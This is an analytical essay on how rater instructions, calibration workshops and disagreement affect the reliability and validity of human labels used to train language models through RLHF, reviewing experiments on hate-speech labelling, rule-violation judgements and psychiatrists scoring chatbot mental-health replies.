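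One reviewer's 5 may be another's 6, as with PRISM's sliders. Ziegler and colleagues asked for scores from 1 to 10 in an early version of the 2019 project, but abandoned them partly for this reason and partly because scores drifted as the models changed. Project Lily can avoid part of this problem because each reviewer scores several replies to the same prompt. If OpenAI uses only the order of each reviewer's scores, it doesn't matter whether a reviewer is generally strict or generous.

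A more serious problem is that the standard itself may be unstable. One reviewer said the guidelines keep changing and are often contradictory. This is one person's account, but Ouyang and colleagues also repeatedly revised their instructions for a team of about 40, and keeping hundreds of people up to date is harder.

A change in instructions can look like disagreement between raters, as with the reward model trained on both of Anthropic's tasks. Suppose that under one version of the guidelines, 90% of reviewers choose a reply with a friendly emoji over the same reply without it, and that after a revision only 10% do. Under either version, two reviewers agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82). A reward model trained on equal numbers of labels from each version gives the two replies the same reward and learns neither rule, even though the reviewers followed both well. If the developer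 records which version applied to each label, it can drop or relabel the older labels.

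## Experiments on instructions: raters asked for an opinion or for a rule

OpenAI trained its raters, selected them and rewrote their instructions within the same projects, so those projects can't show the effect of the instructions alone. Two research teams have tested that effect more directly by giving similar people the same items with different instructions. Both used classification tasks, in which raters put single items into categories rather than compare two replies.

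### Descriptive and prescriptive annotation

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two things a developer might want from raters. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own view, and the labels work like a detailed survey. In prescriptive annotation, raters set their own view aside and apply a rule someone else wrote. PRISM is descriptive by these definitions, and OpenAI's projects are prescriptive.

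Röttger and colleagues think the choice between descriptive and prescriptive labels depends on their purpose. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive labels, and a social media company that wants a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones. They object to not choosing, because the resulting labels neither capture a range of views nor reflect one view consistently. Anthropic's 2022 data come close to this, since the raters had worked examples about honesty but relied on their own judgement about caution.

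The choice also affects how a developer should interpret disagreement. If two raters disagree while applying a rule, one of them has misapplied it or the rule has a gap, and the developer can look for the fault. If they disagree while giving their own opinions, the difference may be what the researcher wanted to find, or one of them may have been careless. A good survey of opinions also needs many raters per item. Röttger and colleagues cite a study that recruited 641 raters for only 15 texts.

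### Sixty raters and 200 tweets

Röttger and colleagues recruited 60 people in the UK through Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. Everyone labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The researchers took the tweets from an earlier project, choosing only those on which the three original labellers had split two to one. This selection makes the experiment a demanding test of instructions, but its figures are a poor guide to ordinary tweets.

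| Instructions | Agreement rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria in detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

(The kappa here is Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters.)

Raters given the short rule agreed with each other no more than raters asked for an opinion. The rule defined hate speech as an abusive post that targets a protected group, or someone for belonging to one, but raters still had to decide what counts as abusive. They also tended to disagree about the same tweets as the opinion group, and Röttger and colleagues infer that both groups were using their own views.

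The raters given detailed guidelines were also asked to be objective and ignore their feelings. The published wording for the short-definition group doesn't include that request, so the two sets of instructions differed in more than length. The guidelines are the more likely cause of such a large jump in agreement, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect.

Röttger and colleagues don't report what share of tweets each group called hateful, but the agreement figures narrow it to two possible values. Fleiss' kappa takes the agreement expected by chance to be p² + (1 − p)², where p is the share of "hateful" labels. For the group with 93.7% agreement and a kappa of 0.78, chance agreement is about 0.71, so one of the two labels made up about 17% of that group's total. In each of the other groups, one label made up about 20%.

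The formula gives the same result for p and 1 − p, so it can't be used to tell which label was rarer. If "hateful" was rarer in every group, the guidelines moved the average verdict by about three percentage points. If "hateful" was rarer in the opinion group and "not hateful" was rarer in the guidelines group, the average moved by more than 60 points. Both possibilities fit the published agreement figures equally well, but anyone can check which is true because the labels are public.

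### Reporting features and judging violations

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) measured the average verdict directly in *Judging facts, judging norms*. They invented four simple codes: a dress code for an office or school, a policy on school meals, a rule about dogs in an apartment building, and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, they collected verdicts on 2,000 photographs or short texts, with 20 people judging each item under each of two sets of instructions.

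One group, which never saw the code, answered yes or no to whether each of the three features was present. The researchers counted a violation if someone answered yes to any of them. The other group read the code, decided whether the item violated it, and selected the features that justified their answer. Since a violation depended only on the three features, the two procedures should give the same verdicts.

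The two groups of raters gave different verdicts for all four codes, and the answers of those who only reported features resulted in more violations. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. The share of items with a statistically significant difference ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals. Among meals whose feature reports showed at least 20% disagreement, the share was 63%.

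Balagopalan and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap. People judging violations knew what the judgement was for, so the researchers told another group of feature raters about the setting, for example that the dogs should suit small indoor spaces. The gap remained, and for comments the proportion of items with a significant difference rose from about 4% to 10%. Asking whether an item complied with the code, instead of whether it violated the code, made no significant difference, and neither did asking about the features before the verdict.

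The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when judging a violation. Wrongly saying that a dog breaks the rules could cause its owner real trouble, whereas wrongly describing it as large is a small factual mistake. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. The gap was larger for meals than for clothing and comments, even though a wrong verdict on clothing or a comment would more obviously reflect on a person.

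Some of the gap may come from the number of questions. One mistaken "yes" among three questions was enough to create a violation, while the people judging the rule answered only one question. If raters had a 5% chance of a mistaken "yes" on each question, three questions would produce at least one 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³). However, the people judging the rule also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often, which counts against this explanation. But they selected those features as reasons instead of answering yes or no to each, and this difference in format could itself have affected their answers.

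In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested five layouts of the same labelling task on 3,000 tweets. They randomly assigned 917 people to the layouts, which all used the same definitions and examples. When people ticked all the categories that applied on one screen, 51.6% of their labels marked a tweet as offensive and 26.8% marked it as hate speech. Both figures were higher in every layout where people judged each category separately, up to 59.0% and 33.5%. This weakens the feature-by-feature comparison as a defence, but it doesn't explain Balagopalan and colleagues' main result, because both of their groups answered yes-or-no questions to reach a verdict.

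### The effect on trained models

Balagopalan and colleagues then trained image and text models on each set of labels and compared the models' predictions with people's judgements of whether new items violated the codes. Models trained on the feature reports were less accurate for all four codes and wrongly predicted violations more often.

The loss of accuracy was about as large as the loss from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels, or from discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For forum comments, switching from feature reports to direct verdicts improved accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model improved it by only 2.1%. (The comment results varied a good deal between training runs, and some of the tests there fell short of significance.)

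The comparison with corrupted labels describes the size of the loss, but the cause was bias rather than label noise. The feature reports pushed the verdict toward a strict reading, so collecting more of them would make the model more confident in that reading.

"Less accurate" also depends on treating the direct verdicts as correct. Balagopalan and colleagues argue that this is justified because such a system is meant to reproduce people's judgement about violations. A landlord who wanted the dog rule enforced to the letter might prefer the feature reports, which raises the question of who should write the rule.

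### Agreement and the average verdict

Röttger and colleagues' experiment shows that instructions can change how much raters agree, and Balagopalan and colleagues' shows that they can change which answer raters favour. Either effect can happen without the other. Suppose 11 of 20 people report that a dog has a prohibited feature, but only 9 of another 20 say it breaks the rule. Two people chosen at random from the same group will agree 48% of the time in both cases, but the majority verdict is reversed.

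A rule can also make raters agree on labels that measure the wrong thing. If raters had to label a tweet hateful whenever it contained a question mark, they would agree on nearly every tweet, but the labels would contain almost no information about hate. Measurement researchers distinguish reliability (getting the same answer again under the same conditions) from validity (measuring what one set out to measure). Detailed guidelines can increase reliability, but assessing validity requires comparing the labels with what they are supposed to measure.

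AI models make the difference easy to see because researchers can run them repeatedly. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven language models label the same 3,000 tweets that Kern and colleagues had used. The median kappa was 0.91 when they repeated a task with the same model and design, but 0.76 when they kept the model and changed the design, for instance by presenting six tweets at once. Across all combinations of model and design, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, even though the definitions never changed. A developer would not detect this variation by checking only that one combination gave consistent answers.

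Better guidelines help AI raters too. In Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc's *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024), refining the guidelines over several rounds raised the models' agreement with human labels by 0.1 to 0.5 on the kappa scale, compared with guidelines written in one go. Cheng and colleagues warn that the human labels also contain mistakes, so closer agreement with them may not make the models more accurate.

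These results also suggest that raters aren't the source of every bias in a dataset. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) argues that biases usually attributed to crowdworkers can come from the instructions that dataset creators write. This probably happened with OpenAI's 2019 instructions for summaries, which didn't tell raters to penalise copying.

### From labelling tweets to comparing replies

A shift in the average verdict may matter less when raters compare two replies. If new instructions make everyone stricter about both to the same degree, the same reply still wins. The result can change when the instructions affect one reply more than the other. Suppose 60% of raters choose a detailed reply over a cautious one when asked which is more useful, but 45% choose it when asked which they would send to a customer. This 15-point drop is similar to the gap for dogs and meals. Under the Bradley-Terry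 formula, it moves the detailed reply's reward from 0.41 above the cautious one's to 0.20 below it.

Balagopalan and colleagues' findings apply more directly when raters score each reply separately or answer yes-or-no questions about it. If a developer asked raters narrow questions about harm, as InstructGPT's researchers did, and used the combined answers to decide which replies were harmful, it might well label more replies harmful than the raters would have if asked for their own judgement. Nobody appears to have tested this on the InstructGPT data.

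The kappa of 0.78 is harder to extend to preference labels. Röttger and colleagues wrote guidelines for one question about short posts. A standard for helpful replies has to cover almost any request and also settle how much accuracy is worth giving up for clarity or warmth. Stiennon and colleagues left that kind of weighing to practice and feedback. Written guidelines without discussion may therefore raise agreement less on preference labels than they did on tweets.

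Outsiders can't easily check what instructions companies gave the raters who labelled data for their commercial models. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), who treat RLHF as both a survey and a form of content moderation, read OpenAI's public reports and product documentation from 2017 onwards. They conclude that companies disclose too little about RLHF for anyone to properly evaluate how the resulting systems handle differing views.

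Searches turned up no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that randomly varied the instructions given to people comparing text replies. The closest is *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), in which people learned how a delivery vehicle scores points in a simple grid game, then compared pairs of short routes. One route might collect more points along the way, while the other made better moves towards the destination.

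Asking which path had better immediate outcomes, instead of "Which path do you prefer?", moved choices slightly but significantly towards the path with more points. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. Only nine people answered each version, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

Training worked better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used worked examples and feedback to teach ten people to count the points on each route and another ten to judge the quality of the moves. Both groups followed their assigned standard significantly more closely than people without this training. When the researchers repeated the training and then switched to a different game, only the people taught to count points still followed their standard more closely. Those taught to judge moves, which was the harder standard, reported more trouble concentrating,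 and the researchers suspect that fatigue explains their result.

All the participants had learned the same scoring system, so the experiment leaves out the disagreements about values that make "helpful" difficult to judge. But the researchers knew the true scores, so they could test what an algorithm learned from each group's choices, which neither classification experiment could do. In the original game, the algorithm reached near-optimal driving more often when it learned from people trained to judge moves than when it learned from untrained people. It did so less often when it learned from people trained to count points, although they had followed their standard well. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to limits on what choices based on point totals can reveal about the underlying rewards.

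## A calibration workshop measured before and after

People in the instruction experiments read a rule or practised applying it. A calibration session adds discussion. Many teams hold such sessions, but few test their raters both before and after. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues, 2026) reports results for seven clinical trainees who coded chatbot replies before and after a workshop.

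### The steps of a session

A calibration session needs a draft guide and a batch of items. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), the report on a language model that Thomson Reuters built for legal, tax and news work, describes checking the guide for known flaws before anyone uses it. A session can't fix a flaw that nobody notices, and raters who learn the guide well will repeat the flaw consistently. The Thomson batch contains many edge cases. Almost everyone prefers a correct, polite answer to a rude, wrong one, so easy items reveal little about how raters understand the standard. The items should also vary, or raters will learn to handle only one kind of difficulty. In *SafeTutors* (2026), a test of AI tutors, raters study a clearly safe reply, a clearly unsafe one and a borderline one for each category of risk, then label 15 or 30 items spread across categories and school subjects.

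Each rater scores the batch alone, because someone who has heard a colleague's score may move their own towards it, especially if the colleague is senior. The team would then underestimate how differently the two understand the standard.

In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a test of AI advice, two raters score ten replies from 0 to 3, then discuss every gap of two points or more. They also check whether either rater scores consistently low. Without this check they could miss a difference in severity, because a rater who scores every reply one point below a colleague never produces a two-point gap. Nobody grades the round, so raters have less reason to guess what others will answer. SafeTutors, by contrast, requires raters to reach 80% agreement with gold labels on the pilot items, which they also discuss as a group. If raters are allowed to correct their answers after the discussion,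 a pass could just mean that they remember it.

The discussion should establish whether the scores differ because of an oversight, an unclear guide or the raters' values. A new rule can fix an unclear guide, but when the raters' values differ, it settles only the label. According to *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of AI content moderation, the purpose of calibration is "not to force agreement on inherently ambiguous cases". Its raters learn when to mark a case as undetermined.

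Someone then has to write down what the group decided. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), three raters and a moderator discussed their disagreements one quality at a time, but they left the scoring anchors unchanged and kept only informal notes. A rater who joined later would have had little to work from. *ShiJianBench* (2026), a test of AI investment advisers, revised its guide after each pilot until agreement was stable, then gave it to two people who had not helped to develop it. Their agreement on 30 conversations was 0.9 for logic and 0.78 for realism, compared with 0.75 and 0.71 for the two main raters. The sample is small, and the paper names the measure (a weighted kappa) only for the main raters, but the newcomers evidently reached agreement without the earlier discussions.

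Raters should then score new items, because on items they have already discussed, they can match the agreed answer from memory even if they can't apply the rule to other items.

Some disagreements will remain, and in the Thomson workflow a neutral quality-check expert resolves them. Without that expert, the more stubborn or senior rater may prevail, or both may settle on a middle score that neither thinks is right. The expert's decision gives the team a usable label, but the team should also keep the original labels, because they record a disagreement between careful raters that may be worth knowing about.

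Teams also need to check for drift after the main work begins. *ESC-Skills* (2026), which tests chatbots that offer emotional support, repeats 5% of items and excludes raters whose two scores differ by two or more points on over 20% of the repeats. In a job of 100 items, that means about five repeats, so differences that large on two of them are enough to exclude someone. Repeats identify erratic raters but can miss a whole group that slowly becomes stricter. A team can detect that shift by mixing items from the original session into later work and comparing the new scores with the agreed answers.

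### Seven trainees and 20 attributes

Badawi and colleagues use "cognitive atrophy" to mean that people become less able to cope and make decisions on their own as they come to rely on a chatbot. The researchers can't observe this in a transcript, so they measure features of replies that might encourage it, such as giving directions where a therapist would help the person reflect.

Three clinical experts wrote a scheme of 20 attributes. Five describe the user's message, for example how emotional it is. The other 15 describe the reply, and five of those are yes-or-no flags, such as whether the reply contains potentially harmful reassurance. The seven reviewers were graduate students in clinical psychology. They read a detailed manual, coded five language models' replies to each message, attended a workshop on their disagreements, and then coded a second round. The experts coded the same material,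 and their consensus served as the gold label.

| Reviewer | Agreement with experts before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 81.2% | 82.8% | +1.6 |
| R2 | 76.6% | 80.2% | +3.6 |
| R3 | 72.7% | 78.7% | +6.0 |
| R4 | 75.6% | 76.4% | +0.8 |
| R5 | 70.8% | 78.6% | +7.8 |
| R6 | 68.3% | 76.1% | +7.8 |
| R7 | 69.9% | 69.0% | −0.9 |

The team dropped R7 because R7 had the lowest agreement across the two rounds and was the only reviewer whose agreement fell. Badawi and colleagues report an average gain of 4.6 points for the remaining six and conclude that the calibration worked. With R7 included, the average gain is 3.8 points. Dropping R7 also raised the panel's final agreement from 77.4% to 78.8% without anyone changing a code. R6 had started below R7, so dropping the weakest reviewer before the workshop would have removed one of the two who improved most.

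Reusing the discussed messages would have inflated the gain further. An appendix says the rounds used different sets, although the paper's main text mentions one shared set of ten messages, which could mean that the reviewers coded the same ten twice. The ten messages were probably two sets of five, because each message produces 80 codes and each reviewer had about 400 codes per round. The second-round results for the user's message also fit sets of five, since the reviewers' rates were 76%, 80% or 92%, which correspond to 19, 20 and 23 out of 25.

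With only five messages in each set, the second set may have been easier. Badawi and colleagues could have checked this by giving half the reviewers the sets in the opposite order. Even if all 400 codes were independent, a reviewer's rate would typically vary by about three points between rounds by chance, so the changes for R1, R2, R4 and R7 could easily be luck. Treating the seven changes as a sample gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 7.0 points for the average gain, before allowing for any difference in difficulty between the sets.

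The study also had no group that coded twice without a workshop, so some of the gain may have come from raters getting used to a long form. R3 left 44 of 400 codes missing or invalid in the first round and none in the second.

### What the reviewers learned to agree on

The gain is in the reviewers' agreement with three experts, not with each other. Badawi and colleagues report agreement between reviewers only for the second round, when pairs matched on an average of 75.6% of codes. R1 matched the experts best and R6 was one of the two reviewers who improved most, but they agreed with each other less than any other pair did, at 68.3%. R1 tended to score lower than the experts and R6 higher, so some difference in severity remained after the workshop.

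The matching rule also raises these percentages. For six attributes, neighbouring scores count as the same, so a reviewer who calls a reply's empathy partly accurate matches an expert who calls it fully accurate. Without this allowance, agreement between pairs of reviewers falls to 69.3%. The rule was the same in both rounds, so it is unlikely to have caused the gain.

Most of the coding asked reviewers to describe replies, not to say which they preferred. Reviewers can record that a reply contains practical advice whether or not they like such advice. The researchers' formula then counts any attempt to solve the user's problem as a sign of risk, even if the recommendation was appropriate. The value judgement is therefore largely in the formula, which a workshop for reviewers can't change.

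The reviewers matched the experts least on the yes-or-no flags, at 73.3% compared with 87.3% for attributes of the user's message. This may be because "potentially harmful" is harder to judge than whether a message asks for help. Badawi and colleagues attribute the low figure to how rarely reviewers raise a flag, but this is doubtful because rare answers lower kappa but usually not the raw agreement rate, and in the main study reviewers raised more than half of the flags for most of the models.

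### Higher agreement, same kappa

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes a smaller recalibration that shows how a rise in agreement can mislead. Two people read 120 records of an AI agent handling airline and retail customers and judged whether the agent had followed company policy. They agreed on 65.0% of the records. After one meeting, they adopted a new rule that an agent complied if the final outcome did, even if the agent had made and corrected a mistake along the way. They then independently judged all 120 records again and agreed on 74.2%.

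Kappa fell slightly, from 0.317 to 0.306. Both raters now answered "compliant" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance from 49% to about 63%. Gwet's AC1, another measure Im had chosen in advance, rose from 0.315 to 0.595. It corrects for chance differently and gives higher values when one answer dominates.

The second round's counts can be reconstructed from the published figures. One rater marked 20 records as violations and the other marked 37, but only 13 were the same. The AC1 correctly indicates that the raters mostly agreed, but someone using these labels to find violations might not notice that the raters disagreed on 31 of the 44 records that either had marked.

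The two raters, Im and a colleague, also judged the same records again, so they may have remembered some of the cases they had discussed. The rule had changed between rounds, and although the new one may well have been better, the two rounds measured slightly different things. Im deserves credit for setting the procedure in advance, allowing only one repeat and releasing the original labels.

### Practice without worked cases

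Raters in *How Annotation Trains Annotators* had much more practice but much less discussion. After labelling a first set of texts, they attended a session to ask questions and clear up technical misunderstandings, but the organisers deliberately discussed no example texts. Each rater then labelled 174 or 175 more texts before labelling the first set again. Overall agreement on which social influence techniques appeared rose only from an alpha of 0.319 to 0.327, a difference that chance could easily explain.

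The raters' average certainty in their answers nevertheless rose from 3.67 to 3.92 out of 5, and they rated their own competence more highly. Confidence is therefore weak evidence that raters share a standard.

Labels can improve without agreement rising, so the researchers also compared how well models learned from the labels made before and after the workshop. A model given 30 labelled texts as examples in its prompt matched the raters' labels on other texts slightly better with the later labels than with the earlier ones, with overlap scores of 0.536 and 0.521, where 1 is a perfect match. The same raters had labelled the test texts in between, so the later examples may have matched better because they shared habits the raters had picked up along the way, rather than because they were more correct.

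These results can't be compared directly with the trainees' 3.8 points, because the tasks and measures differ. They are consistent with the idea that raters need to work through actual cases together, but testing that idea would require an experiment that randomly assigned raters to a workshop or to the same amount of practice.

### Frame-of-reference training

For decades, personnel psychologists have run experiments of that kind on people who rate employees' performance. Frame-of-reference training closely resembles a calibration session. Trainees learn what each quality means, see examples of behaviour at each level, practise on recorded performances and find out how their scores compare with experts' scores.

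*Rater Training for Performance Appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) combined the early studies and found that the training improved accuracy by about 0.83 standard deviations. *Rater Training Revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) combined over four times as many studies and found a smaller improvement of about 0.50 standard deviations, which means the average trained rater is more accurate than about 69% of untrained raters.

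These studies compare trained with untrained people, so they are stronger evidence that teaching a shared standard works than the seven trainees' gain is. But they measure "accuracy" as closeness to experts' scores, as Badawi and colleagues do. In many of the experiments, students rated short recordings soon after their training, so the results don't show how long the effect lasts in a paid job. An employee's punctuality is also easier to define than the helpfulness of an answer, so the training may work less well for preference labels.

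### How many labels is agreement worth?

Higher agreement has a price in staff time, and a simple model suggests what a developer gets for it. Suppose every pair of replies has one right answer and each rater gets it wrong with probability e, independently of the others. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

p = (1 − e)² + e²

which rearranges to

(1 − 2e)² = 2p − 1

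An agreement rate of 65% implies that raters are wrong 22.6% of the time, and 75% implies 14.6%.

Errors weaken every pattern in the labels. If flawless raters would choose the more cautious reply 60% of the time, raters who err 22.6% of the time choose it 55.5% of the time, and those who err 14.6% of the time choose it 57.1% of the time. The lean away from an even split shrinks from 10 points to about 5.5 and 7.1. The number of labels needed to detect a small lean is roughly proportional to the inverse square of its size, and so to 1/(1 − 2e)², or 1/(2p − 1), where e is the error rate and p is the agreement rate. Raising agreement from 65% to 75% therefore reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of 0.50/0.30, or about 1.7. A developer would learn as much from 10,000 labels at 75% agreement as from nearly 17,000 at 65%.

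When raters choose each answer equally often, 2p − 1 also equals kappa. This is why Im's raters gained less than their agreement rate suggests. Their agreement rose from 65.0% to 74.2%, which the formula converts to a 1.6-fold increase, but their kappa didn't rise at all. In preference data, developers can keep the two answers roughly balanced by randomizing which reply appears first.

The same reasoning gives a rough dollar value for the trainees' workshop. If the experts were always right and every code were a choice between two answers (many had three), the seven reviewers' improvement from 73.6% to 77.4% would be worth about 35% more labels. The main coding cost $6,528, so that many extra labels would cost around $2,300. Training the reviewers and running the workshops cost $1,500, which is less than the gain was worth if the workshop caused all of it. Adding the $2,500 for the experts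 to calibrate and write the manual brings the total to $4,000, which is more than the gain was worth, but a larger job could spread the experts' cost over many more labels.

### Experiments that add label noise

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) supports this scaling mathematically. It studies a version of Direct Preference Optimization that allows for a known share, e, of reversed labels, and proves a limit on how far the trained model falls short of the best one. This limit is proportional to 1/(1 − 2e) and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so keeping it constant takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as when none are reversed.

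Real training runs can be more sensitive. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) varied the amount of noise in preference labels for summaries and dialogue. They found that raising the noise rate by 10 percentage points could lower the trained model's win rate by 30 points. The effect may not be as large on every dataset. OpenAI's summary project, for instance, gained nothing from leaving out the raters with lower agreement.

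Noise in the test labels also distorts a reward model's measured accuracy. Suppose a model picks the truly better reply 80% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the raters'. It will agree with the raters on 66% of pairs if they err 22.6% of the time, and on 71% if they err 14.6% of the time. A developer who calibrates the people labelling the test set could therefore see measured accuracy rise by five points without changing the model. To find out whether calibration improved the training data, the developer has to test the old and new models on the same labels.

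### When the disagreement is about values

The calculation assumes there is one right answer. Suppose nobody makes mistakes, but 77.4% of raters want the cautious reply about sleeping medicine and 22.6% want the informative one. Two raters chosen at random will agree 65% of the time, the same rate as if everyone wanted the cautious reply but mislabelled 22.6% of pairs. The formula would count the minority's labels as errors.

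A workshop might persuade some of the minority, so that 85.4% choose the cautious reply. Agreement would rise to 75%, and the labels would nominally be worth 1.7 times as many uncalibrated ones. The cautious reply's lead in reward would grow from 1.23 to 1.77. But the developer would learn nothing more about what the original raters wanted, and would have a worse estimate of how many wanted information. Collecting more labels from the same calibrated raters wouldn't correct that estimate.

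The independence assumption can also fail. If a workshop leader convinces the raters that a dangerous dose is safe, the formula would count their shared mistake as an improvement.

As with PRISM, repeat ratings help to separate mistakes from firm values. If raters disagreed only because of independent mistakes, they would match their own earlier labels about as often as they matched each other's. The raters of social influence had an average alpha of 0.442 with their own earlier labels, compared with 0.319 between different raters in the first round. They may have remembered some texts after a few weeks, but the gap suggests that part of their disagreement was stable. A developer who treated all the disagreement as noise would overestimate how many labels a workshop could save.

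## Three psychiatrists who disagreed after calibration

The clinical trainees moved closer to a panel of experts after their workshop, but those experts had written the standard themselves. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) gave three certified psychiatrists a shared standard and a calibration session before they began work, but the psychiatrists still disagreed a great deal. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement was principled and that better calibration could not have resolved it. The first claim has some support, but the study can't establish the second.

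### The session and the scores

The researchers wrote messages from imaginary users in distress and varied how serious the problem was and how openly the user described it. One user mentions only that their after-work routine has become "more... elaborate", while another says outright that they are drinking far more than before. Four models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) each produced 90 replies.

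Each psychiatrist scored all 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight factors: severity of potential harm, likelihood of harm, correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, boundaries and actionability (whether the reply suggested practical next steps). On every factor, 5 was the best score, and a rubric described what each score meant. In the 90-minute session, the psychiatrists went through the scales and anchor points, scored practice examples and discussed where their scores differed. They then scored the replies alone, without knowing which model had written each one.

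The ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening. Differences between the replies therefore accounted for 9% to 30% of the variation in scores. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 indicates poor reliability.

Jafari and colleagues also measured disagreement in points, as the average distance of the three scores from their mean. It was 0.598 for replies about suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. In their abstract, they describe suicide and self-harm as the most divisive subjects, although the figure for hallucinations was slightly higher, at 0.602. The gap between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant, but a significant result is easier to find when comparing a category near the top of the list with the one at the bottom. The gap was also only 0.14 of a point, and the psychiatrists disagreed in every category.

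### A score of 2 for 332 replies

The boundaries factor covers how clearly a reply communicates the model's limits and when the user needs professional help. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. In an interview, C explained that a high score required an explicit reminder that the model was an AI and not a professional, and was surprised at how few replies included one. C insisted on the reminder because a model has almost no information about the user, such as how isolated they are, whom they might consult or what care they can get.

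Rater A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. A gave 170 replies a score of 4, and C gave 163 of those (96%) a 2. Jafari and colleagues treat this overlap as evidence of fundamentally different standards, but C gave a 2 to 92% of all replies, so about 157 of the 170 would have received a 2 from C even if the two raters' scores were unrelated. C's explanation shows the difference in standards more clearly than the overlap does.

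The rubric allowed both readings. It defined a 2 as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans" and a 4 as a clear statement of the model's role plus a recommendation of professional care where warranted. A reply that refers the user to a therapist, offers no diagnosis and never mentions being an AI would partly fit both scores, because it lacks a disclaimer but recommends professional care. C gave weight to the missing disclaimer and A to the referral, although on a strict reading A's 4 also needed the role statement.

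One extra scoring rule, such as "A referral without a statement that the speaker is an AI scores 2," could have removed most of this disagreement. A rule that gave such a reply 4 would have worked equally well, so agreement would not show which score is right. Whoever chose the rule would be deciding how much it matters to remind a distressed person that they are talking to a machine. That question is partly factual. Jafari and colleagues suggest that strict boundaries may reduce over-reliance but alienate people who have little other support. Testing this would require studying users rather than further discussion among psychiatrists.

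### Three clinical outlooks

After the scoring, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes and identified three outlooks. Rater A put safety first and began by asking of each reply, "could this hurt someone?" Rater A generally scored a reply well if it avoided harm, even if it offered little help. Rater B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and considered a safe reply a failure if it was so cold that the user closed the chat. Rater C emphasised culture and development, because a reply that suits one community might be wrong for another.

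These are recognisable positions in psychiatry, and C's explanation of the boundaries scores fits them well. But the researchers looked for explanations in the interviews after seeing the pattern of scores, and only one psychiatrist held each outlook. The three also differed in experience (four, 13 and eight years) and in whether they treated children, adults or both. Nobody tested whether other psychiatrists with the same outlooks would score alike.

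In the rubric, a 5 for harm means that no harm is foreseeable, so C's averages of 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood make C the least worried of the three about harm. Jafari and colleagues interpret these scores the opposite way. They write that C, having given the highest scores for harm, saw the replies as the most dangerous, and they present this as part of a unified, demanding outlook. Under the rubric, C was strict about boundaries and empathy but lenient about harm, which may still be a coherent view but differs from the one the paper describes.

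The study also has no repeat ratings. C's 332 identical scores are clearly stable, but some of the disagreement on the other factors may have come from individual psychiatrists scoring inconsistently, especially since each gave 2,880 scores.

### Severity and narrow ranges

The ICC that Jafari and colleagues used counts a difference in severity as disagreement, even if two raters rank the replies the same way. The published averages allow a rough check of how much this matters. If each psychiatrist had given every reply their own average score for a factor, severity would be the only source of disagreement. The table compares the disagreement this would produce with the actual disagreement, averaged over the four models.

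| Factor | Average scores (A, B, C) | Single-rater ICC | Disagreement from severity alone (points) | Actual disagreement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | 3.82, 3.54, 2.13 | 0.087 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Empathy | 4.19, 3.65, 2.94 | 0.204 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33, 3.96, 4.78 | 0.161 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Active listening | 3.94, 3.72, 3.54 | 0.295 | 0.14 | 0.43 |

Fixed differences in severity between the psychiatrists could explain nearly all of their disagreement about boundaries but only a small part of their disagreement about active listening. Correcting for severity would therefore leave agreement on active listening poor, which supports Jafari and colleagues' view that the problem goes beyond strict and lenient scoring.

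The same check changes the meaning of their most striking statistic, a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.203 for boundaries. They take it to mean that when one rater scored high, the others systematically scored low. But if one rater gave every reply a 1, another gave every reply a 2 and the third gave every reply a 3, alpha would be −0.5 even though no two raters disagreed about the order of any two replies. The ICC for boundaries is slightly above zero, so when one psychiatrist scored a reply higher than usual, the others tended, very weakly, to do the same.

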